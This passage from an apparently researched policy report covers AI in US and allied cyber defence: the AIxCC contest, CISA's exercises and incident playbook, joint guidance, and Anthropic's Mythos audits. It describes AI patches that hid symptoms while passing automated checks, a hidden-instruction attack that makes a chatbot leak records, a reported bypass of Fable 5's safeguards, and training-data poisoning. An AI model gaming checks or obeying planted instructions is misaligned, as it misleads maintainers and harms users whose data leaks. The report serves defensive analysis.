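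The final scores also depended heavily on whether the systems kept running. One task, based on the network analysis program Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably disabled the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori, which finished second and third. Lacrosse, which finished last, ran out of memory early. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system using only basic techniques could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

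### Wrong patches

The teams took very different risks with their patches. The table shows each team's final score, how much it spent, and how many patches it submitted, not counting duplicates.

| Team | Score | Spending | Patches | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 37 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 24 | 79% |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 63 | 32% |
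| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 60 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 4 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 3 | 33% |

Of the seven teams' 202 patches, 99 (49%) were correct. Most of the failures came from Theori and Fuzzing Brain and occurred in bursts on a few tasks.

Automated checks do not catch every wrong patch. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two AI patching tools from 2025 and checked whether each patched program could still be built, no longer crashed and passed its usual tests. Experts then reviewed the patches that passed these checks and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and 26 of 57 from a simpler tool that Team Atlanta built.

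Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause, for instance by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations. Another made an image program produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A maintainer who relied only on the automated checks would have accepted all the rejected patches.

### Real flaws and the cost per task

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C programs and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches. The software's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the 18. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Every team found at least one. At the semifinal, the only real flaw found was a bug in the database software SQLite3, according to DARPA (2024).

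DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. Carney's slides define this as the cost of one successful submission, which could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a set of linked findings. DARPA compared the figure with the rewards companies pay for bug reports, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the comparison is misleading because a single flaw could produce several successes for each team.

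The $152 figure probably includes duplicates as well. The seven teams spent $359,000, which would pay for about 2,360 successes at $152 each, but Zhang and colleagues' figures add up to only 590 submissions without duplicates, including the wrong ones. Dividing the $359,000 by the 54 planted flaws they found gives about $6,600 each. This is too high as an estimate for a single system, since seven systems searched the same code and also found real flaws. But it leaves out the two years of work spent building the systems.

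### What a contest and a field pilot can each measure

DARPA's organisers knew where they had planted flaws, so they could see that the systems had missed nine. Nobody knows how many flaws exist in a working government network, so a tool that finds ten may have found nearly all of them or hardly any. The contest's count of real flaws has the same limitation, because nobody knows how many others remain in the 54 million lines of code that the systems searched.

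A contest also gives every system the same material, which makes comparison fairer. But its success rate applies only to the kinds of flaw the organisers planted, which were flaws that an input could trigger in programs whose source code was available. The organisers left five tasks out of the scoring because those tasks had no harnesses. Government networks also contain commercial products whose code the agency may not have, and misconfigured devices that no search of source code would reveal.

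CISA's pilot could show how the tools worked for the analysts who had to use them. A contest that banned human involvement would not have shown the time analysts spent learning a product or their difficulty explaining its behaviour. An agency could measure both by planting known flaws in a realistic network and having its analysts search for them with and without AI. CISA's controlled environment may have allowed something like this, but the fact sheet does not describe the tests.

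The pilot's lukewarm findings are compatible with the contest's 86% result. CISA tested products that were on sale by the end of 2023 as part of its existing services, while the contest tested research systems that specialists had built for source code and that ran on models from 2025.

### Later events

Both sets of results are out of date as measures of what AI can do, because models improved sharply in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example and expect stronger models to allow simpler systems than those the finalists built. By November 2025, CISA planned to test AI-drawn maps of the routes an attacker could take through a network. Costello, its chief information officer, thought AI could also pick out the most important vulnerabilities, according to CDO Magazine.

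Lagonsin (2026) reported in *CISA uses Anthropic AI to scan federal code for flaws* that by July 2026 a CISA team was using Mythos to audit government source code. A month earlier, President Trump had gone further than the 2023 pilots by directing agencies, in Executive Order 14409, to modernise government networks with advanced AI tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

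## Exercises with AI developers and guidance with allies, 2023 to 2025

CISA could test AI products on its own work, but private companies run most AI systems, and CISA could not order them to report attacks. In 2024 and early 2025, it tried to persuade companies to share information about attacks voluntarily. Meanwhile, cybersecurity agencies in several countries wrote joint advice for people who build and use AI.

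### The exercises of 2024

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through how they would respond to an imagined attack. CISA held its first one on AI on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that plans and shares information with companies, organised it. According to CISA, more than 50 experts took part in the four-hour exercise.

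Participants in CISA's first AI tabletop exercise came from AI companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Scale AI, from security firms such as Palo Alto Networks and HiddenLayer, and from the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that 15 companies took part and that the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. CISA's list of participants does not name Anthropic or Google, but it ends with "other leading technology firms".

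The participants discussed an attack that compromised an important AI system in several stages. CISA gave no details at the time but later posted the scenario on its page about the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that the exercise helped CISA and the companies learn whom to contact on the other side after an AI incident. He said it also began to give them a shared vocabulary, and told CyberScoop that an "AI incident" could mean an attack on an AI system or an AI-created threat to another system. These gains are modest, but several of the AI companies had never worked with the JCDC before.

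CISA held another exercise in September 2024 at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco. Scale AI said more than 90 experts attended, including some from the financial sector. The exercise simulated an attack on a financial services company, and participants used it to test a draft of CISA's playbook for sharing information about AI incidents.

In *Thoughts*, Joseph Lucas, who took part in one of the exercises, praised CISA for running it but thought "information sharing" was too broad a goal. Such a group may include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and the company may trust the Justice Department and the Defense Department with different information. Lucas suspected that companies already had enough channels for sharing and held back because the risks seemed greater than the benefits. If so, a better reporting process would not help much unless it also changed those risks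 or benefits.

Lucas also doubted that AI incidents needed their own process, since hospitals and banks already have ways to share information about attacks. That is a fair point about a stolen password to an AI company's servers, but it is less convincing when the weakness is in the model's behaviour, because the developer may have no patch to issue and can only retrain the model or filter its inputs.

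CISA does not appear to have published an assessment of how well the participants responded in either exercise, so outsiders cannot tell whether the September group was better prepared than the June group.

### What the playbook asks companies to share

CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, six days before President Trump began his second term. CISA wrote it with federal, foreign and private partners, for companies that develop, supply or use AI. The playbook does not require anyone to report anything.

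In the playbook, CISA asks a company that suffers an attack or finds a vulnerability in an AI system to describe what happened, how it noticed, which system was affected and what it has done in response. The company should include technical traces, such as the web addresses the attacker used, and mark how widely CISA may share the information. CISA also invites companies to share suspicious activity before it becomes an incident.

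Suppose a company runs a chatbot that can read customer records. An attacker uploads a document with hidden instructions that make the chatbot send some records to an outside address. The company would send CISA the address and the hidden text, and explain how the chatbot came to obey it. CISA's analysts would check these details and compare them with other reports. They could then warn other companies without naming the victim, help the chatbot's supplier deal with the weakness, or publish an advisory. CISA could also distribute the address through its Automated Indicator Sharing service.

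The hidden text is harder to use than the address, because a firewall can block a specific address but an attacker can reword an instruction in many ways. Other companies would probably learn more from the explanation of why the chatbot obeyed, but that may be what the chatbot's owner least wants competitors to read.

### Legal protection for sharing, and its lapses

When a company shares evidence of an attack, customers might sue over the data it handed over, and regulators might object to competitors exchanging information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this legal risk. Officials often call it "CISA 2015", though it is older than the agency with the same initials.

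The law protects companies from liability when they monitor their systems and share threat information with the government or each other, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. It also exempts the sharing from antitrust law and the shared information from public-records requests. In return, companies must remove personal information before sharing anything. This can be a lot of work for an AI company, because its evidence may consist of users' conversations with a model. The liability protection covers only monitoring and sharing, so customers can still sue over the attack.

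Congress gave the law a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for short periods.

| Dates | Status of the protections |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under the bill that reopened the government |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under an annual spending bill |
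| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap spending bill |

Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* and Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) cover the first two renewals, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) covers the third. The February 2026 renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley. Companies that had shared information during a lapse were therefore protected, but they could not have known at the time that they would be.

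The lapses seem to have done little immediate damage. CISA kept its indicator-sharing service running, as it had promised (Bloomberg Government, *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses*, 2025). During the first lapse, CISA official Nick Andersen said sharing was "holding steady" (The Record, *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*). He credited CISA's reputation but gave no figures.

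Michael Daniel, the former White House official, has less reason to flatter CISA. He now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange intelligence about attacks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he had not seen "too much change" either, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Such an effect would hurt AI developers in particular, since many of them are new to these arrangements. It would also be hard to detect, because nobody can count the companies that would otherwise have joined.

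Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, is the main obstacle to a long renewal. He wants the bill to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed a ten-year extension and accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency. In November 2026, 35 industry groups asked Congress to extend the protections through the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (2026). The House version would extend them until 2035. They otherwise expire on 11 December 2026.

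The law does not mention AI, so renewing it would not settle how far it covers AI. A method of defeating a security control counts as threat information, and a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards could well qualify. Daniel told Roll Call he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need to share. But he wanted Congress to add others, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. Experts consulted by GAO thought uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

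### The guidelines of November 2023

Cybersecurity agencies had already told developers how to prevent such attacks. Britain's NCSC and CISA led the writing of the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in late November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, including every member of the G7, as ITPro's *NCSC announces global guidelines on AI security* reported. The other endorsements came from the remaining Five Eyes countries, Australia and New Zealand, and from Chile, Czechia, Estonia, Israel, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore and South Korea. China did not sign, though it had joined a more general declaration on AI safety at Britain's Bletchley Park summit earlier that month.

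The guidelines follow an AI system through four stages of its life.

| Stage | What developers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Work out how attackers could harm the system, and consider security when choosing a model | Restrict the actions that the system can trigger |
| Development | Check suppliers, protect data and models, and record where they came from | Be ready to switch if a supplier is not secure enough |
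| Deployment | Protect the computers and the model, plan for incidents, and test before release | Have testers attack the system first |
| Operation and maintenance | Monitor inputs and behaviour, control updates, and share lessons | Test a major update as if it were a new version |

Much of this is ordinary software security. The rest covers ways AI systems differ from other software, such as an attacker's ability to corrupt a model through its training data or extract private information by asking it questions. The agencies also wanted developers to take responsibility for their customers' security. A hospital that buys an AI product usually cannot inspect the training data, so it makes sense to give this work to the company that can.

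The agencies thanked Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, for contributing to the guidelines. Their involvement probably made the advice more practical, but it also meant that the companies helped set expectations for themselves. The guidelines contain no minimum scores, deadlines or pass-fail tests for developers.

### Later joint guides

Most organisations use AI without building it. In January 2024, Australia led the writing of a joint guide for these users, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, which CISA, the NSA and the other Five Eyes cyber centres also signed.

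In April 2024, the NSA's AI Security Center released its first publication, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which expanded on the last two stages of the 2023 guidelines. The NSA had created the centre in September 2023 to promote the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and at military suppliers, according to MeriTalk. The guide is mainly for military suppliers and owners of national security systems who run AI made by others (NSA, 2024). CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity centres of the other Five Eyes countries co-published it.

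The guide adds technical detail that the 2023 guidelines lack. It advises organisations to check a model's digital signature or checksum (a short code calculated from the file) before running it, to see whether anyone has altered the file. They should also try the model in an isolated environment first, keep the weights in protected storage that few people can access, and secure the interfaces through which other programs send the model requests. These measures protect a finished model from outsiders. The agencies did not issue joint guidance on environments for testing powerful new models until October 2026.

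A checksum cannot show whether a model was trained on bad data. In May 2025 the NSA's centre, CISA, the FBI and cyber agencies in Australia, Britain and New Zealand published guidance on this problem, *AI Data Security*. It describes three risks: data from an unreliable source, data that someone has deliberately corrupted, and data that no longer resembles what the system receives in use, which can happen without an attacker.

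Corrupting training data can be cheap. Developers often download training data from lists of web addresses, and some of the listed sites later expire. An attacker can buy an expired site and replace its contents before a developer downloads them. Carlini and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of either of two large image collections in 2022. The guide recommends recording where data came from and publishing a checksum for each item. Checksums let a developer detect changes made after a page was listed, but they don't help if the page was already harmful by then.

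In December 2025 CISA and Australia's cyber centre led a guide on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as the pressure in a gas pipeline. Partners included the NSA's centre and the German and Dutch cyber agencies. An AI system's mistakes in this setting can injure people, so the guide is more cautious than the earlier ones. The agencies asked operators to consider whether they needed AI at all and, if they used it, to keep a person responsible for decisions and a way to run the plant without it. They advised against letting large language models make safety decisions. They preferred designs that send data out of the plant for analysis, so that a compromised AI system has no route back to the controls.

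### Britain's code and the European standard

Britain went further by turning its advice into requirements that an outsider could check. In January 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which it developed with the NCSC. The voluntary code has 13 principles.

Unlike the 2023 guidelines, the code assigns each measure to the developer, the organisation operating the system, or the people in charge of the data, and it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For instance, an operator shall log what users and the system do, so an assessor can ask to see the logs. The code also adds a fifth stage to the life cycle, the safe disposal of models and data that an organisation no longer needs.

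The government always meant the code to become an international standard, and submitted it to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI published a technical specification based on it in spring 2025. National standards bodies then voted to make the specification a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI announced in January 2026. National bodies must adopt a European Standard and withdraw any of their own standards that conflict with it.

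Companies do not have to follow EN 304 223 unless a law or contract requires it. Meeting the standard also does not by itself show that a product complies with the EU's AI Act, because the European Commission asked two other standards bodies to write the supporting standards for that law. But a hospital or ministry buying an AI system can now name one document in its contract and ask for evidence that the supplier meets it. Buyers had little way to check suppliers against the 2023 guidelines.

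### The NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC also published two assessments of the sort of attacks organisations should expect, one in January 2024 covering the next two years and another in May 2025 covering the period to 2027. British intelligence assessments use a fixed scale of phrases, each of which stands for a range of probabilities.

| Published | Forecast | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
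| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| January 2024 | Attackers will make more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| May 2025 | AI will further shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences do not improve | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
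| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, will occur before 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |

In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help mostly with existing methods, such as writing convincing fraudulent emails, and to help less skilled attackers the most. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a case that fits this expectation. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign, getting in through weak passwords on devices that did not require a second proof of identity.

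In November 2025, within six months of the NCSC's forecast that fully automated attacks were unlikely, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model for 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. People still supervised the campaign, so it was not fully automated. But it came much closer than a reader would expect from the word "unlikely" without knowing that the NCSC uses it for a chance of about one in three.

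The forecasts are hard to check. The NCSC did not say how little human involvement would count as "fully automated", and nobody has a reliable count of attacks with and without AI, so there is no agreed test even for the forecast about attack volume, which the NCSC rated almost certain. The forecast about exploitation times has held up best, since by June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies were describing the change as already under way.

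### Evidence of uptake

The agencies rarely measured whether anyone followed all this advice. When the 2023 guidelines came out, the NCSC and CISA promised to review them regularly and asked for feedback on how organisations had implemented them. Neither agency appears to have published the feedback it received or a count of developers that follow the guidelines. CISA also does not appear to have said how many reports it has received under the playbook.

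Other evidence is thin and not very encouraging. In a 2024 survey for the British government, nearly half of the businesses that used or planned to use AI had no security practices specific to it. The survey came after the 2023 guidelines but before the code, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of whether the guidance worked. In November 2026, experts consulted by GAO still named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for organisations using AI in their defences. The playbook had not solved that problem, though sharing might have been worse without it.

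There is still a good case for voluntary guidance. CISA had no power to impose security rules on AI developers, so the realistic alternative in 2023 was no guidance. Agencies from 18 countries could agree on advice far sooner than their governments could have agreed on a treaty. Companies may also speak more openly to an agency that cannot punish them. Congress deliberately made information sharing under the 2015 law voluntary, and the exercises depended on competitors' willingness to discuss their weaknesses with each other.

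A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, but the requirement takes effect only once CISA issues a detailed rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline, and the White House had been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. The rule would give CISA reports that companies would never have volunteered, including some about attacks on AI systems. It would cover AI developers only if they count as critical infrastructure operators, so many would still report mainly through the playbook.

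## Access to restricted AI models and the audit of US government code, 2026

In its playbook, CISA asked AI companies to share what they knew about attacks. By spring 2026, cybersecurity agencies also wanted to use a model that one of those companies, Anthropic, was withholding from the public. Anthropic first gave access to several dozen organisations, which did not include CISA.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

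On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company had found that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had not trained the model for security work, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The ability came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously, so other developers could expect to reach it by making their models better at programming.

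Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several flaws that people and older tools had missed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw, which can happen when a line fails only on unusual values.

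Anthropic meant Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The company gave Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

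### Flaws found, confirmed and patched

Anthropic published its first detailed figures on 22 May in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). In a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had fixed in total, though Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser.

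Anthropic gave fuller figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos flagged 23,019 possible flaws, which is the source of the 23,000 figure. The table covers the more serious ones.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
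| Found to be real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Mythos overrated the severity of real flaws more often than it reported flaws that did not exist. Of the 1,752 reports that people checked, 165 (9%) were false alarms, and another 493 (28%) described real flaws that were less serious than the model had rated them. Six independent security firms did most of the checking, which makes these rates more credible than a developer's usual claims about its own product. But people had checked only 28% of the serious reports, and the rest may be less accurate.

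Only 14% of the disclosed flaws had patches. That rate was bound to rise, since many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days and some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. Others asked for reports before they had been checked, so the 530 disclosed flaws included 175 that nobody had verified.

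### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in court with the US government when it announced Mythos. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. DHS, CISA's parent department, told its staff to block Anthropic's tools for all DHS users, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

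Judge Rita Lin of that court suspended the president's order and the designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also noted that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos while calling the company a threat.

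The Pentagon had made a parallel designation under another law, which Anthropic challenged in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Lin had found no real basis for such a fear. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

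The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its own work, but Lin's ruling against the wider ban remains in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The NSA gets access before CISA

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos by April despite the Pentagon's designation. Two sources confirmed this to Axios, and one said use was spreading within the department (Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). They did not explain what the NSA was doing with the model. Other organisations were mostly using it to scan their own systems for flaws, but the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so its purpose may have been different.

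CISA had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model on 21 April, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model's risks and benefits around the time of its launch. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, was reportedly testing Mythos, and the Treasury was negotiating for access. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, was among the officials seeking access for more civilian agencies.

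The February ban does not fully explain why CISA lacked access to Mythos, because Lin had suspended the ban almost two weeks before Anthropic announced the model. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get access. Members of a private online group had reportedly obtained unauthorised access to Mythos, according to CSO Online's *CISA last in line for access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026).

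*White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reported that in early June officials discussed having CISA use Mythos to scan the networks of all federal agencies for flaws, including those visible from the internet. It also reported that agencies' technology chiefs were frustrated because they had received so little guidance from Cairncross's office that they were asking companies what Mythos could do. A central scanning team would have spared each agency from negotiating its own access and learning to use the model, but it would have left CISA, which was understaffed, to sort the findings for the whole civilian government.

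CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, about two months after its launch. A week later it still had no clear White House guidance on how to use the model, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

### What is known about the code audit

On 7 July, Reuters' *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026) cited three unnamed people who said that CISA was scanning repositories of government source code. One said the scanning was the work of CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which assesses agencies' security and stages practice attacks on them. Two said the audit had already found "a large number" of vulnerabilities.

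Reuters could not establish how much code the team had examined, what kinds of flaw it had found or how serious they were. CISA and Anthropic did not answer Reuters's questions. CISA does not appear to have published any results since then, including the number of flaws, the agencies involved or the number of patches.

It is also unclear whether this audit was the central scanning role that officials discussed in June. That proposal concerned agencies' networks, and a network scan finds different flaws from a source code audit.

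In June, Senator Mark Warner said he had heard from the head of the NSA that Mythos needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems". *CISA Deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026) takes the quotation from The Economist and cites an Associated Press report in which a US official confirmed that a testing exercise had found flaws in highly sensitive systems. The official's account supports the claim that Mythos found such flaws. The evidence for "almost all" systems is weaker because it is second-hand, and Warner's remark does not specify what access the testers gave the model at the start. Neither account concerns CISA's audit.

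### How an audit with a model works

CISA has not described its method, but such audits usually follow similar steps. Suppose an agency has a program that lets the public upload application forms. The auditors copy the program's source code into an isolated environment and build it there, so that tests cannot damage the real service.

The model first maps the code to find where outside data enters the program. Several copies can then examine different parts at once. Anthropic offers security teams a tool that organises this work, sorts the results and drafts reports.

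One copy of the model might find that the program uses the name of an uploaded file without checking it. An attacker might be able to choose a name that makes the program overwrite another file on the server. The copy writes a test upload and runs it. If the other file changes, the flaw is probably real.

An analyst then repeats the test, judges how serious the flaw is and checks whether someone has already fixed it. The analyst reports the flaw to the team responsible for the program, and the team writes a patch. The last step is to run the test again and check that the program still works.

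False alarms often arise because the model lacks full information about how the agency runs the code. A separate server might remove dangerous file names before the program receives them. The model's test might call part of the program directly, in a way that no outside user could. The repository may contain old code that the agency no longer runs.

Two copies of the model may describe the same flaw in different words, creating duplicate reports. A faulty function that a program uses in twelve places may also produce twelve reports, although one patch would fix them all. But if five agencies have copied that function into their own programs, the flaw needs five repairs. "A large number" of vulnerabilities could therefore mean many reports of a few flaws, or a great deal of repair work.

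Checking reports takes up much of an audit's time. If an analyst needed four hours for each report, 1,000 reports would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. At the rates in Anthropic's open-source scan, about 94 of those reports would be false alarms and 624 serious flaws. Tarre (2026) pointed out in *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* that people still had to verify and fix whatever Mythos flagged for CISA.

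### The bar on foreign users

In early June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

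The order did not require a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*), but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it considered this the only way to be sure of complying. Online services do not normally know their users' nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they now needed to check them, and called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

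The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to the company, the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a way to defeat them broadly.

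The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders have only Anthropic's version. If that version is right, the dispute shows why such safeguards are hard to design. A defender would ask the model to find and fix flaws, but an attacker could make the same request to learn where they are. A safeguard that blocked every such request would make the model useless for defence.

The government lifted the restriction around the start of July. CISA could probably keep working until then, because the order did not cover Mythos Preview, the model CISA had received.

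### Agencies outside the United States

Britain is the clearest case of a foreign government with access. The NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos through the AI Security Institute, according to Axios. The institute also tested Mythos Preview and found it was the first model to complete both of the institute's multi-step simulated attacks. In the US, a testing centre reportedly had the model too, but CISA still had to wait for its own access.

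Axios did not report the terms of Britain's access, such as whether the agencies could scan government code or had to share what they found with Anthropic. Less is known about other countries. New Zealand's NCSC did not say which frontier models it could access or on what terms. Anthropic promised in May to work with allied governments on adding partners. Its June expansion reached more than 15 countries, but the company described the new members by industry and did not list any cybersecurity agencies.

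The June order showed how easily such access could be lost. It covered all foreign nationals, including allied officials, so a British agency that relied on Mythos 5 would have lost it overnight through no fault of its own.

### Who should have had access

Anthropic had a strong case for withholding Mythos from the public in April, because about 99% of the flaws it had found had no fix and anyone with the same model could have looked for them. In May the company admitted that no AI developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

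But a head start is useful only if defenders can patch their software before attackers get similar models. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, and wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards a public release would need. By 12 June it had released Fable. Either its safeguards improved very quickly or it became more willing to accept the risk.

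Organisations without access to Mythos still benefited when those with access fixed widely used software. An agency whose staff used Firefox, for example, got Mozilla's patches without using Mythos itself. But nobody outside government was likely to audit a program that a single agency had written for itself, so if that agency was excluded from Mythos, the program was not searched.

This makes CISA's two-month wait hard to justify on security grounds. Giving the model to one more vetted government team would have added little risk when dozens of companies already had it. The wait also made it harder for CISA to advise power companies, banks and others that look to it for help setting priorities. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to Anthropic, the White House or CISA itself.

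In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing's membership list with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. This opened its strongest models to more defenders, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

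## The clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found by AI, 2026

AI models can find software flaws faster than people can confirm, record and fix them. Several organisations may also search the same software and report the same flaw. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for these reports. The government named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle.

### More reports than repairs

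Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find through Project Glasswing. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck analysed the 2 November version, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported his results.

| Project Glasswing's findings, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
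| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – reported to maintainers, no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| – fixed | 217 |

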